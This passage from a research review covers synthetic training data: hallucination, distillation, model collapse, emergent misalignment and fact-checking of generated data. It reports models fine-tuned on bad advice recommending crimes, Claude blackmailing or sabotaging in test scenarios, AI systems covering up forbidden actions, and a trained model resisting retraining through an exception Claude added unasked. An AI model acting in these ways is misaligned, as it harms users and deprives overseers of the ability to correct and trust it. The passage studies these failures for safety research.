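Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had already recommended early stopping in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which introduced the method of sorting facts that Kaplan and colleagues reused. They found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and that hallucination rises roughly in line with the number of unknown facts learned. They also recommended filtering out unknown facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that a less drastic measure, adding a small number of known facts late in training, eases the problem.

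Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model responds to questions it could never have answered. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions that differed only in the unfamiliar questions. The correct answers to those questions were spread evenly from A to D in one set and were always B or C in the other. Both models favoured the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the second set moved towards choosing B half the time and C the other half.

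Kang and colleagues explain this through the training loss. A student can't easily learn the right answer to a question far outside its knowledge, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. It then gives that kind of answer whenever a question looks unfamiliar.

The team could therefore change the habit by changing the labels. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the trained model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity. So a dataset's refusals need to be on questions that are unfamiliar to the model being trained. If a teacher model confidently answers every question about rare drug interactions, the student will tend to do the same, even if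 all of the teacher's answers are true.

Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. In one test, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so. Reward models, such as the preference models described earlier, had a similar weakness. If all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training set were correct, it learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true. Kang and colleagues found that overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones, and that training reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar material made biographies and plot summaries more factual.

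This need not conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' evidence against a general habit of answering, because they measured the loss of facts the model had known, while Kang and colleagues studied questions whose answers it had never known. Both kinds of damage can happen in one training run.

### A teacher that knows more than its student

Distillation makes unfamiliar answers likely, because developers usually pick a teacher that is larger and better informed than the student. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the effect with Meta's 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Each model answered trivia questions. The researchers kept its correct answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know", then trained the smaller model on each resulting dataset.

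Neither dataset should have taught falsehoods, apart from a few mistakes in the answer key. Even so, at five checkpoints the student made on average 125% more errors on new questions when it had trained on the larger model's data. It also gave 11% more correct answers and said "I don't know" less often. At the last checkpoint, out of 17,524 questions, it had:

- 426 wrong and 6,614 right after training on its own data;
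- 1,134 wrong and 7,475 right after training on the larger model's data.

The larger model's data led the student to attempt 1,569 more questions, resulting in 861 more right answers and 708 more wrong ones. That might be a fair trade in a quiz, but not in advice about drug interactions. Errors increased at all five checkpoints, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the increase ranged from 44% to 234% and the researchers tried only one pair of models.

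*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On questions that depend on recall, students had commonly picked up a teacher's overconfidence without the facts to support it. The paper traced that overconfidence to the teacher's reinforcement learning.

### Answers that are simply wrong

False answers lower accuracy more directly. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in particular domains. The original model scored between 96% and 100% in those domains and beat nearly every version trained on a significant share of wrong answers. The fine-tuned models came close to it only when at least 90% of their training answers were correct. Training on wrong answers can also change a model's behavior more generally, which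 the next section covers.

Correct examples don't always undo an error that a student model already has. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that when a model strongly prefers a wrong answer before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning tends not to correct it. To fix this, the researchers first trained the model on ordinary text about the facts in question. If a student wrongly learned in pretraining that spacing the tablets makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin, a few good answers may not be enough to correct the error.

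Wrong answers can help if the data marks them as wrong. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that a few hundred plausible wrong answers, labelled as such, improved accuracy more than thousands of correct ones. The method works for choosing between candidate answers but is awkward to use for writing them, and the researchers stress that they tested a restricted domain. The result still suggests that the bad warfarin answer is harmful because it was mislabelled, and that it would have been a useful training example if the judge had marked it as the worse of the two.

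### When model-written data reduces hallucination

Some experiments have found that models trained on generated data are more accurate than models trained on human-written data. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained three 7-billion-parameter models to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, using either Wikipedia text or text that each model had written itself. They also compared two filters. One kept claims that Wikipedia supported, and the other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a claim is true. The table gives the share of claims in the trained models' medical definitions that Wikipedia supported.

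| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| Wikipedia | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims that the probe accepted | 64.1% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 41.1% | 47.9% | 41.2% |
| Model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supported | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| Model's own text, claims that the probe accepted | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

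These results agree with Kaplan and colleagues' more than they first appear to. Removing true but apparently unfamiliar claims from the Wikipedia text improved all three models. For two of the three, training on the model's own unfiltered text, which was familiar but full of errors, worked less well than training on Wikipedia. The best training data was both familiar and filtered. Part of the improvement over the untrained models came from brevity, since Mistral's definitions shrank from about 66 claims to about 9 after training on Wikipedia, but the researchers matched the number of claims across the main training sets. A probe of this kind would probably pass a falsehood that the model strongly represents as true, so it offers little protection against errors that the teacher and student models share.

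In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) studied a customer-support assistant for a Samsung television. They trained Llama 3 8B on either 534 questions from crowdworkers or 416 question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the television's manual. Three annotators checked 100 answers from each trained model and found hallucinations in 13 or 14 answers after training on the crowdworkers' questions, 9 after training on pairs from GPT-4o, and 7 after training on pairs from Llama 3 itself.

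Llama 3 wrote the answers to the crowdworkers' questions too, so this did not compare human answers with synthetic ones. GPT-4o or a researcher then cleaned those answers, while GPT-4o cleaned all the fully synthetic data. The difference between 7 and 14 in 100 answers could also be due to chance.

The main difference from the earlier experiments is that this assistant receives the relevant passage of the manual with each question, so it can read facts from the passage and training doesn't require it to store new ones. Familiarity still seemed to matter. When Lewis and colleagues mixed data from the two teachers, choosing the pairs that were relatively more familiar to Llama 3 gave a factual accuracy score of 0.910, against 0.883 for the least familiar. Adding 100 examples where the passage lacked the answer and the correct reply was to say so reduced hallucinations to 6. That version was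 the only one with significantly more good answers than the original model.

### Repeated rounds of training on generated text

Developers also use today's models to write training data for their successors, so an error can pass through several generations. Researchers call the worst outcome model collapse, and the best-known demonstration is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises how models that train on their predecessors' output concentrate on common patterns and lose rare ones, until they produce nearly the same text whatever the input.

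Sampling alone can produce this loss. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare drug interaction, and each generation of the model trains on 10,000 documents produced by the previous generation. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is a 37% chance that the first batch will leave the interaction out. After five rounds, the chance that it has vanished is about 73%, and it can't return unless someone adds outside data. Limits on what a model can represent, and a tendency to learn easy patterns first, add to the loss.

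Keisha and colleagues repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia text mixed with its own continuations, and tested its knowledge of history, geography, religion and general facts. At first the model kept its knowledge. Then its answers stayed well formed but became increasingly wrong, and with enough generated text it stopped following instructions. The decline began early when all the text was synthetic and much later when a quarter was. A developer who checked only for fluent, well-formatted answers would miss the second stage. In a test on world religions, training on text about that subject slowed the loss from 0.84 points of accuracy per generation to 0.05, though this result comes from one small model and 100 questions.

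*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and trained on them. When the models generated text without a prompt, the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. The 7B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 29.0 to 26.0. When the 7B model was instead trained on a billion tokens from a curated set of existing text, its average rose to 60.6, so the extra training itself did not cause the drop.

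These declines are slow, and alignment data usually comes from a more careful process, with chosen prompts and some checking. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when models improve by training on their own output, the improvement comes from what people build into that process. They tried one filter, which sorted texts by how predictable they were to the model, and it never raised the average score above its starting point. Such a filter adds no outside information about which texts are true.

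The main reply to fears of collapse is that developers need not throw away human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but reports that accumulating real data across generations can mitigate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of the first claim for a simple bell-shaped distribution. After *T* rounds with no real data, the expected distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

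1 − exp(−*T*²*d*/(128π*n*)),

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions and *n* the smallest sample size. With *d* = 100 and *n* = 10,000, this guarantees a distance of only about 0.002 after ten rounds, but more than 0.6 after 200. The same work shows that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture. Yet Keisha and colleagues cite research in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused "strong" collapse. The two findings use the word differently. In the second, collapse means that adding more data stops improving the model, which can happen without any runaway decline. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) likewise counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data.

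Another proposal is to use several teacher models. Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning on text from several models preserved more variety than fine-tuning on text from one. More variety does not ensure accuracy, however, because a falsehood that all the teachers learned from the same web pages will remain in the mixed data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), which studied networks of models that train on one another's output, found that real data still helped stabilise them.

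Filtering has stronger support when the filter can recognise good answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data did much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written set. But repeated filtering also pushes a model towards whatever kind of answer the filter tends to accept. If a judge gave higher scores to long and reassuring answers, each round would push the model further towards them. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a filter can even cause the loss of variety it is meant to prevent, when an organisation accepts only generated data that resembles its own narrow collection. A hospital that checked new examples against its own records might discard true answers about conditions it rarely treats. Having several organisations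 contribute to a shared reference reduced the problem.

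## How generated examples change a model's general conduct

The bad warfarin answer makes a false statement about drugs and shows an assistant reassuring someone in danger. A student model trained on many such answers may learn that conduct along with the false facts. In several experiments, models fine-tuned only on bad code or bad advice recommended crimes and gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to their training data. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad conduct.

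### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code that contained a hidden security hole. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but they discovered that it also gave toxic and malicious answers to general questions.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), emergent misalignment did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The educational control is especially informative because those models learned much the same skill as the models that became misaligned. The two insecure-code datasets differ in whether the code implies that the assistant is supplying a teaching example or harming a user who trusts it.

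The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model from Alibaba. Its measured size also depends on how researchers count bad answers. Under one common rule, a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and a reply counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position* (2026), a sceptical review of research on misalignment, cites a rate of only 4.01% from a later experiment with misaligned code.

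### Bad advice written by a model

Advice produces a stronger effect than code. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Claude or GPT-4o wrote all three datasets, so they are the kind of synthetic data a developer might buy or generate.

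The most detailed comparison is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which covered eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers, then asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

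Training on each set of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. One model was trained on examples that contained only bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the team classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples. Even if the two kinds are equally harmful, anyone who cleans data by looking for glaring mistakes is likely to miss the subtle ones. A reviewer would remove an answer that told patients never to see a doctor, but might well keep the one about taking ibuprofen with food.

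### Why narrow training has broad effects

The leading explanation is that the student infers what kind of speaker would write such answers. During pretraining, a model reads text by many kinds of people and characters and learns to imitate each one. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then lower the training loss by making the model write more like a malicious or careless character. That character also has views about money, power and the law, so the model's answers change even on subjects far from the fine-tuning data.

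A calculation with made-up numbers shows how little evidence such an inference might need. Suppose the odds that an assistant's answers come from a careless speaker start at 1 to 1,000, and that a careless speaker is ten times as likely as a careful one to give the bad warfarin answer. One bad answer raises the odds to 1 to 100, and four raise them to 10 to 1. If the user had asked for a wrong answer to use in a lesson, a careful speaker would have been just as likely to give it, so the odds would not have changed. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the calculation accounts for the result of the educational control.

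Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. One feature that grew stronger after training on bad answers normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their conduct. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a different feature, linked to understatement, which fits the soothing tone of the warfarin answer.

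The team also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy". A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the team suspects that training drew on something already present in the model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in models that had been behaving well. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Human-written fiction may therefore be the source of the character that models show after training on bad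 synthetic advice.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Erosion alone does not easily explain why Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, since a model without safety training should have little to lose. Safety training did seem to help under reinforcement learning, where models without it became substantially worse. Vetter and colleagues' results are consistent with both processes, because bad training data also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

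*Position* questions whether data has to be bad to cause misalignment. Its experiments used models fine-tuned on two harmless sets of preferences, one about aesthetics and one about scatological matters. Of the coherent replies to general questions, 5.88% and 4.52% were misaligned, slightly above the 4.01% cited for bad code. But 24% and 13% of all replies were too incoherent to count, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the models more generally. These results are a good reason to distrust misalignment rates of around 5% when there is no control trained on harmless data. They are much less useful for explaining a rate of 40% from a model that is almost always coherent, or the contrast between correct and incorrect advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

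### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. When the incorrect answers were subtly wrong health advice, a 25% share was enough. Insecure code had an effect only at 75%, and it was mild. The team warns that 25% is not a safe limit, since earlier research on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

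The feature for morally questionable characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Monitoring this feature would have warned a developer of a problem that testing only the finished model's answers would have missed.

These shares are hard to compare with the error rates of ordinary generated data, because GPT-4o deliberately wrote each bad answer in these experiments to be wrong. A helpful teacher model might make one slip in a long, otherwise sound answer, which suggests little about its intentions. A modest rate of accidental errors is therefore probably less dangerous than the same rate of deliberate ones, though the mixtures did not test this directly.

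*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated each example's effect on the trained model and found that some bad examples caused far more misalignment than others. The worst examples for one model were not the worst for another, so a developer cannot simply reuse one model's list of harmful examples for another. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose as the model fit the data more closely, as measured by training loss, and changing the learning schedule did not prevent this.

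### Which repairs work

A small amount of good data reverses much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to programming, left 0.5% misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still more common at the end of the repair than before the training on insecure code.

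Because a short final stage of training can have such a large effect, Wang and colleagues advise developers to focus their checks on data used near the end. *An Emergent Mirage*, which retrained models back and forth between good and bad financial advice, argues that the effect is brittle. This makes a model easier to repair, but it also gives developers less reason to assume that the repair will last through more fine-tuning.

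Other repairs work during training on the bad data. One, inoculation prompting, adds an explicit context for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn it as its normal conduct. It works on much the same principle as Betley and colleagues' educational control. Another, activation steering, directly adjusts the model's internal activity. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes these two as the best available defences.

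The evidence for filtering out bad examples is mixed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites research by Xiao and Aranguri in which filtering realistic datasets reduced misalignment. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filters often work surprisingly badly. They studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired through supervised fine-tuning. They traced two of these, confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher model.

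For some small groups of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Replacement may work better because it gives the student examples of better conduct, whereas deletion only removes examples of the trait and leaves the student to learn from the old teacher's other answers. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry the traits.

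### Advice, documents and stories that teach good conduct

If training on examples of bad advice can worsen a model's general conduct, training on examples of good conduct might improve it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude with fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios on average.

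They first trained on scenarios much like the tests, with answers in which Claude always behaved well, but the improvement was small. Results were much better when the answers also explained Claude's ethical reasoning. The advice conversations described earlier, in which the user faces the dilemma, did just as well with far less data.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in test scenarios |
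|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the tests generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training also removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying problem.

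In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's reasons and state of mind. The team thinks that Claude had been treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had learned about fictional AIs in training. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. This is again the persona explanation, but here the training data moves the model towards a better character.

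When the team rewrote the documents as questions and answers, the trained models recalled the constitution less accurately and hallucinated more about it. The team suspects that a model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts may learn that the assistant makes things up. Kang and colleagues found similar behavior in models trained on unfamiliar trivia.

The benefits of the documents survived later reinforcement learning, although that training itself aimed at harmless behaviour. Even Claude Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, so the team doubts that the model fully identifies with the character it has learned about. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

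Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Good scores in fictional dilemmas were evidently not enough to establish how models would act elsewhere.

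Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that Claude had not optimised for, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results need not contradict Lindsey, because a method that reduces deception on one benchmark can reduce it on another and still have little effect on a failure that nobody has yet measured.

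### Synthetic documents in pretraining

Tice and colleagues introduced the good examples much earlier, during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and varied only the material about AI. About 1% of the training text was synthetic documents written by other models, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each document showed an AI in a high-stakes situation choosing a good or bad action. The finished models answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

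| Material about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of percentages is the better test because the documents retold the scenarios behind the first. In both columns, adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. After both models were trained further as assistants and given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points. The good documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so a developer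 who used them would still need to check the later fine-tuning data.

Choosing between two written options also differs greatly from acting as an assistant. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers added 230,000 documents between pretraining and reasoning training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the good documents helped and the bad ones did harm, though the effects were smaller. In realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tasks where the model acted on its own, average scores did not differ significantly among the three models.

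The bad documents sometimes led to better conduct than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. Tice and colleagues also saw a hint of this, as their model with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one after assistant training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning but not safety, while Kutasov and colleagues used it to train for harmlessness. That difference may explain why the benefits lasted in one case and faded in the other, but the two studies also used different documents and models.

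The model that writes the examples can also change what they teach. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, described using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents meant to teach a model to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception he had not requested, which allowed a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it saw, although the same method taught it other unusual beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude's later explanation of its own motives is weak evidence. Still, the case gives developers a reason to read the instructions used to generate a dataset as well as samples of the documents.

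### Could a model learn distrust instead?

The online essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the speculative objection that a more capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated, because nothing else in its training text would refer to the events they describe. Earlier research by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that models can learn to give less weight to unreliable sources. Once the model understood how developers had trained it, it might see the documents as an attempt to control what it believes about the world. Many human stories describe a child who discovers such a deception and rebels. If the model adopted that character, it could become distrustful and deceptive in ways that are hard to notice.

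No experiment has shown this, and the essay's author concedes that the evidence is weak. One commenter replied that a model given a good character early should be less likely to resent its later training. The commenter also cited Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned. The author answered that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, while Tice and colleagues used 11 billion, and that even in Slocum's experiments, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world had proved brittle.

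Another commenter doubted that the model would single out these documents, since developers use synthetic text for many other purposes. The commenter added that the model would have to understand its situation while training on them, or recall them in detail much later. The author replied that text that purports to describe the world may matter more to a model than exercises that build a skill.

All three commenters supported telling the model what the documents are for. The first doubted that this would make the documents less effective. Kutasov and colleagues' stories partly do this already, because they are clearly fictional and do not present their events as real.

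## Checking generated data for false content

A developer who finds the bad warfarin answer before training can delete it, correct it or mark it as the worse of its pair. Finding it takes evidence about warfarin, and checks differ mainly in where that evidence comes from. Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on what any model has learned, while a vote among a teacher's own answers adds no outside evidence. This section covers human experts last only because of their cost. They know things the teacher doesn't, but they can read only a small part of a large dataset.

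| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code or matching an answer | A program and tests, or an answer and a key | Pass or fail | Faults that no test covers |
| Comparing claims with a source | An answer and a collection of documents | A verdict on each claim | Errors that the documents don't directly contradict |
| Measuring agreement | Several answers from one model | A majority answer or a disagreement score | Errors the model makes every time |
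| Asking a judge model | A question and an answer | A verdict or score | Errors the judge would make itself |
| Asking a human expert | A sample of records | Verdicts, corrections and reasons | Errors outside the sample |

### Running code and matching answers

Developers can check a generated program by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. They can check a mathematics answer with a short script that extracts the final result and compares it with an answer key. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing a test is evidence that a solution is wrong, but passing shows only that it has none of the faults the tests cover.

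Many test suites have gaps that let wrong code pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The auditor searched for such solutions over repeated attempts, so wrong code should pass less often in ordinary generation. But a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so generating more solutions doesn't make the error less frequent in the data.

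Answer-matching scripts mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that matching rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Scripts often reject a correct answer because of its format, for example when they don't recognise 0.5 as 1/2.

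The tests may also be synthetic. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied a process in which a model writes the programming problems, the solutions and the tests. Human coders reviewed the tests for 300 solutions and judged only 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the two kinds of test was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.07).

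This kind of check can cover little of the warfarin answer. A script could check the response to "Do these drugs interact?" against an interaction database, but a correct "yes" would not show whether the advice about spacing the tablets is right.

### Checking each claim against a source

Longer answers need a procedure that handles one claim at a time:

1. A model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
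2. A search system finds the most relevant passages for each claim in a trusted collection.
3. A verifier model reads the claim and the passages, and labels the claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or ambiguous.
4. A rule turns the labels into a decision, such as deleting the claim, rejecting the answer or sending it to an expert.

The bad warfarin answer makes at least three claims: ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, taking it with food makes the combination safe, and spacing the doses a few hours apart does too. A passage about bleeding risk should refute the first. For the second, the search may return sound advice to take ibuprofen with food, and a careless verifier could count that as support, even though food protects the stomach without removing the interaction. There may be no passage that directly refutes the third, so the verifier would have to combine one on how long warfarin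 acts with another on why the drugs interact. If it doesn't, it will label the claim "no evidence", and a developer who deletes only refuted claims will keep the most dangerous part of the answer.

Splitting an answer into claims is the more reliable step. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were unclear without their context. Lost context still matters in medicine, because advice such as "take the tablets with food" can be wrong for a patient on warfarin.

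The later steps work much less well. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on generated answers about mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked the errors. For each claim, the best search system retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, and GPT-5.4 judged the claim against those passages. The results below come from a subset whose labels five clinicians had double-checked.

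| Labels counted as an error | Share of clinicians' errors caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 55.8% | 47.1% |

On SciFact, a benchmark of short claims that experts wrote from research papers, the same system caught 81% to 97%. Results on such benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how a check will handle a conversational medical answer. A passage may give a child's dose by body weight when the claim gives an adult's dose in milligrams, or describe men when the claim is about pregnant women.

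Better components didn't solve the problem. When only refuted claims were counted, checking with live web search caught 15% to 17% of the errors, and giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason didn't help. Mistral Small 3, a small older model, caught the most at 34.9%, but only 64% of its written reasoning was sound, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. Judging from the percentages, the subset held about 86 errors, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

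The search query can also bias the evidence. Huang and colleagues searched with the claim itself, which may favour passages that share its wording. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks generated encyclopedia articles, searches with only the subject's name so that an article cannot affect which evidence is used to judge it. However, a search for "warfarin" alone may miss the passage needed to check a particular claim.

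### Why agreement fails when the teacher is consistently wrong

When no source is available, a developer can ask the teacher the same question many times and treat agreement as a sign of truth. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) filters reasoning problems this way. The model writes a problem with a target answer and then solves it several times, and the filter drops the record if the majority answer differs from the target.

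A majority vote among a teacher model's drafts filters out occasional errors, but it also makes the teacher's most common answer more common still, even when that answer is wrong. If a teacher gives the wrong warfarin advice in 85% of its drafts, the majority of 15 independent drafts will be wrong 99.94% of the time.

A related method, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is high when the answers have many different meanings and zero when they all have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the method on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing gives 50%. The rate was 82% to 92% for errors that varied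 between samples, but only 36% to 54% for the repeated ones.

Larger models made fewer varying errors, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Agreement therefore becomes a weaker check as teachers improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors is repeated, and agreement can't detect repeated errors.

### Judge models and panels of judges

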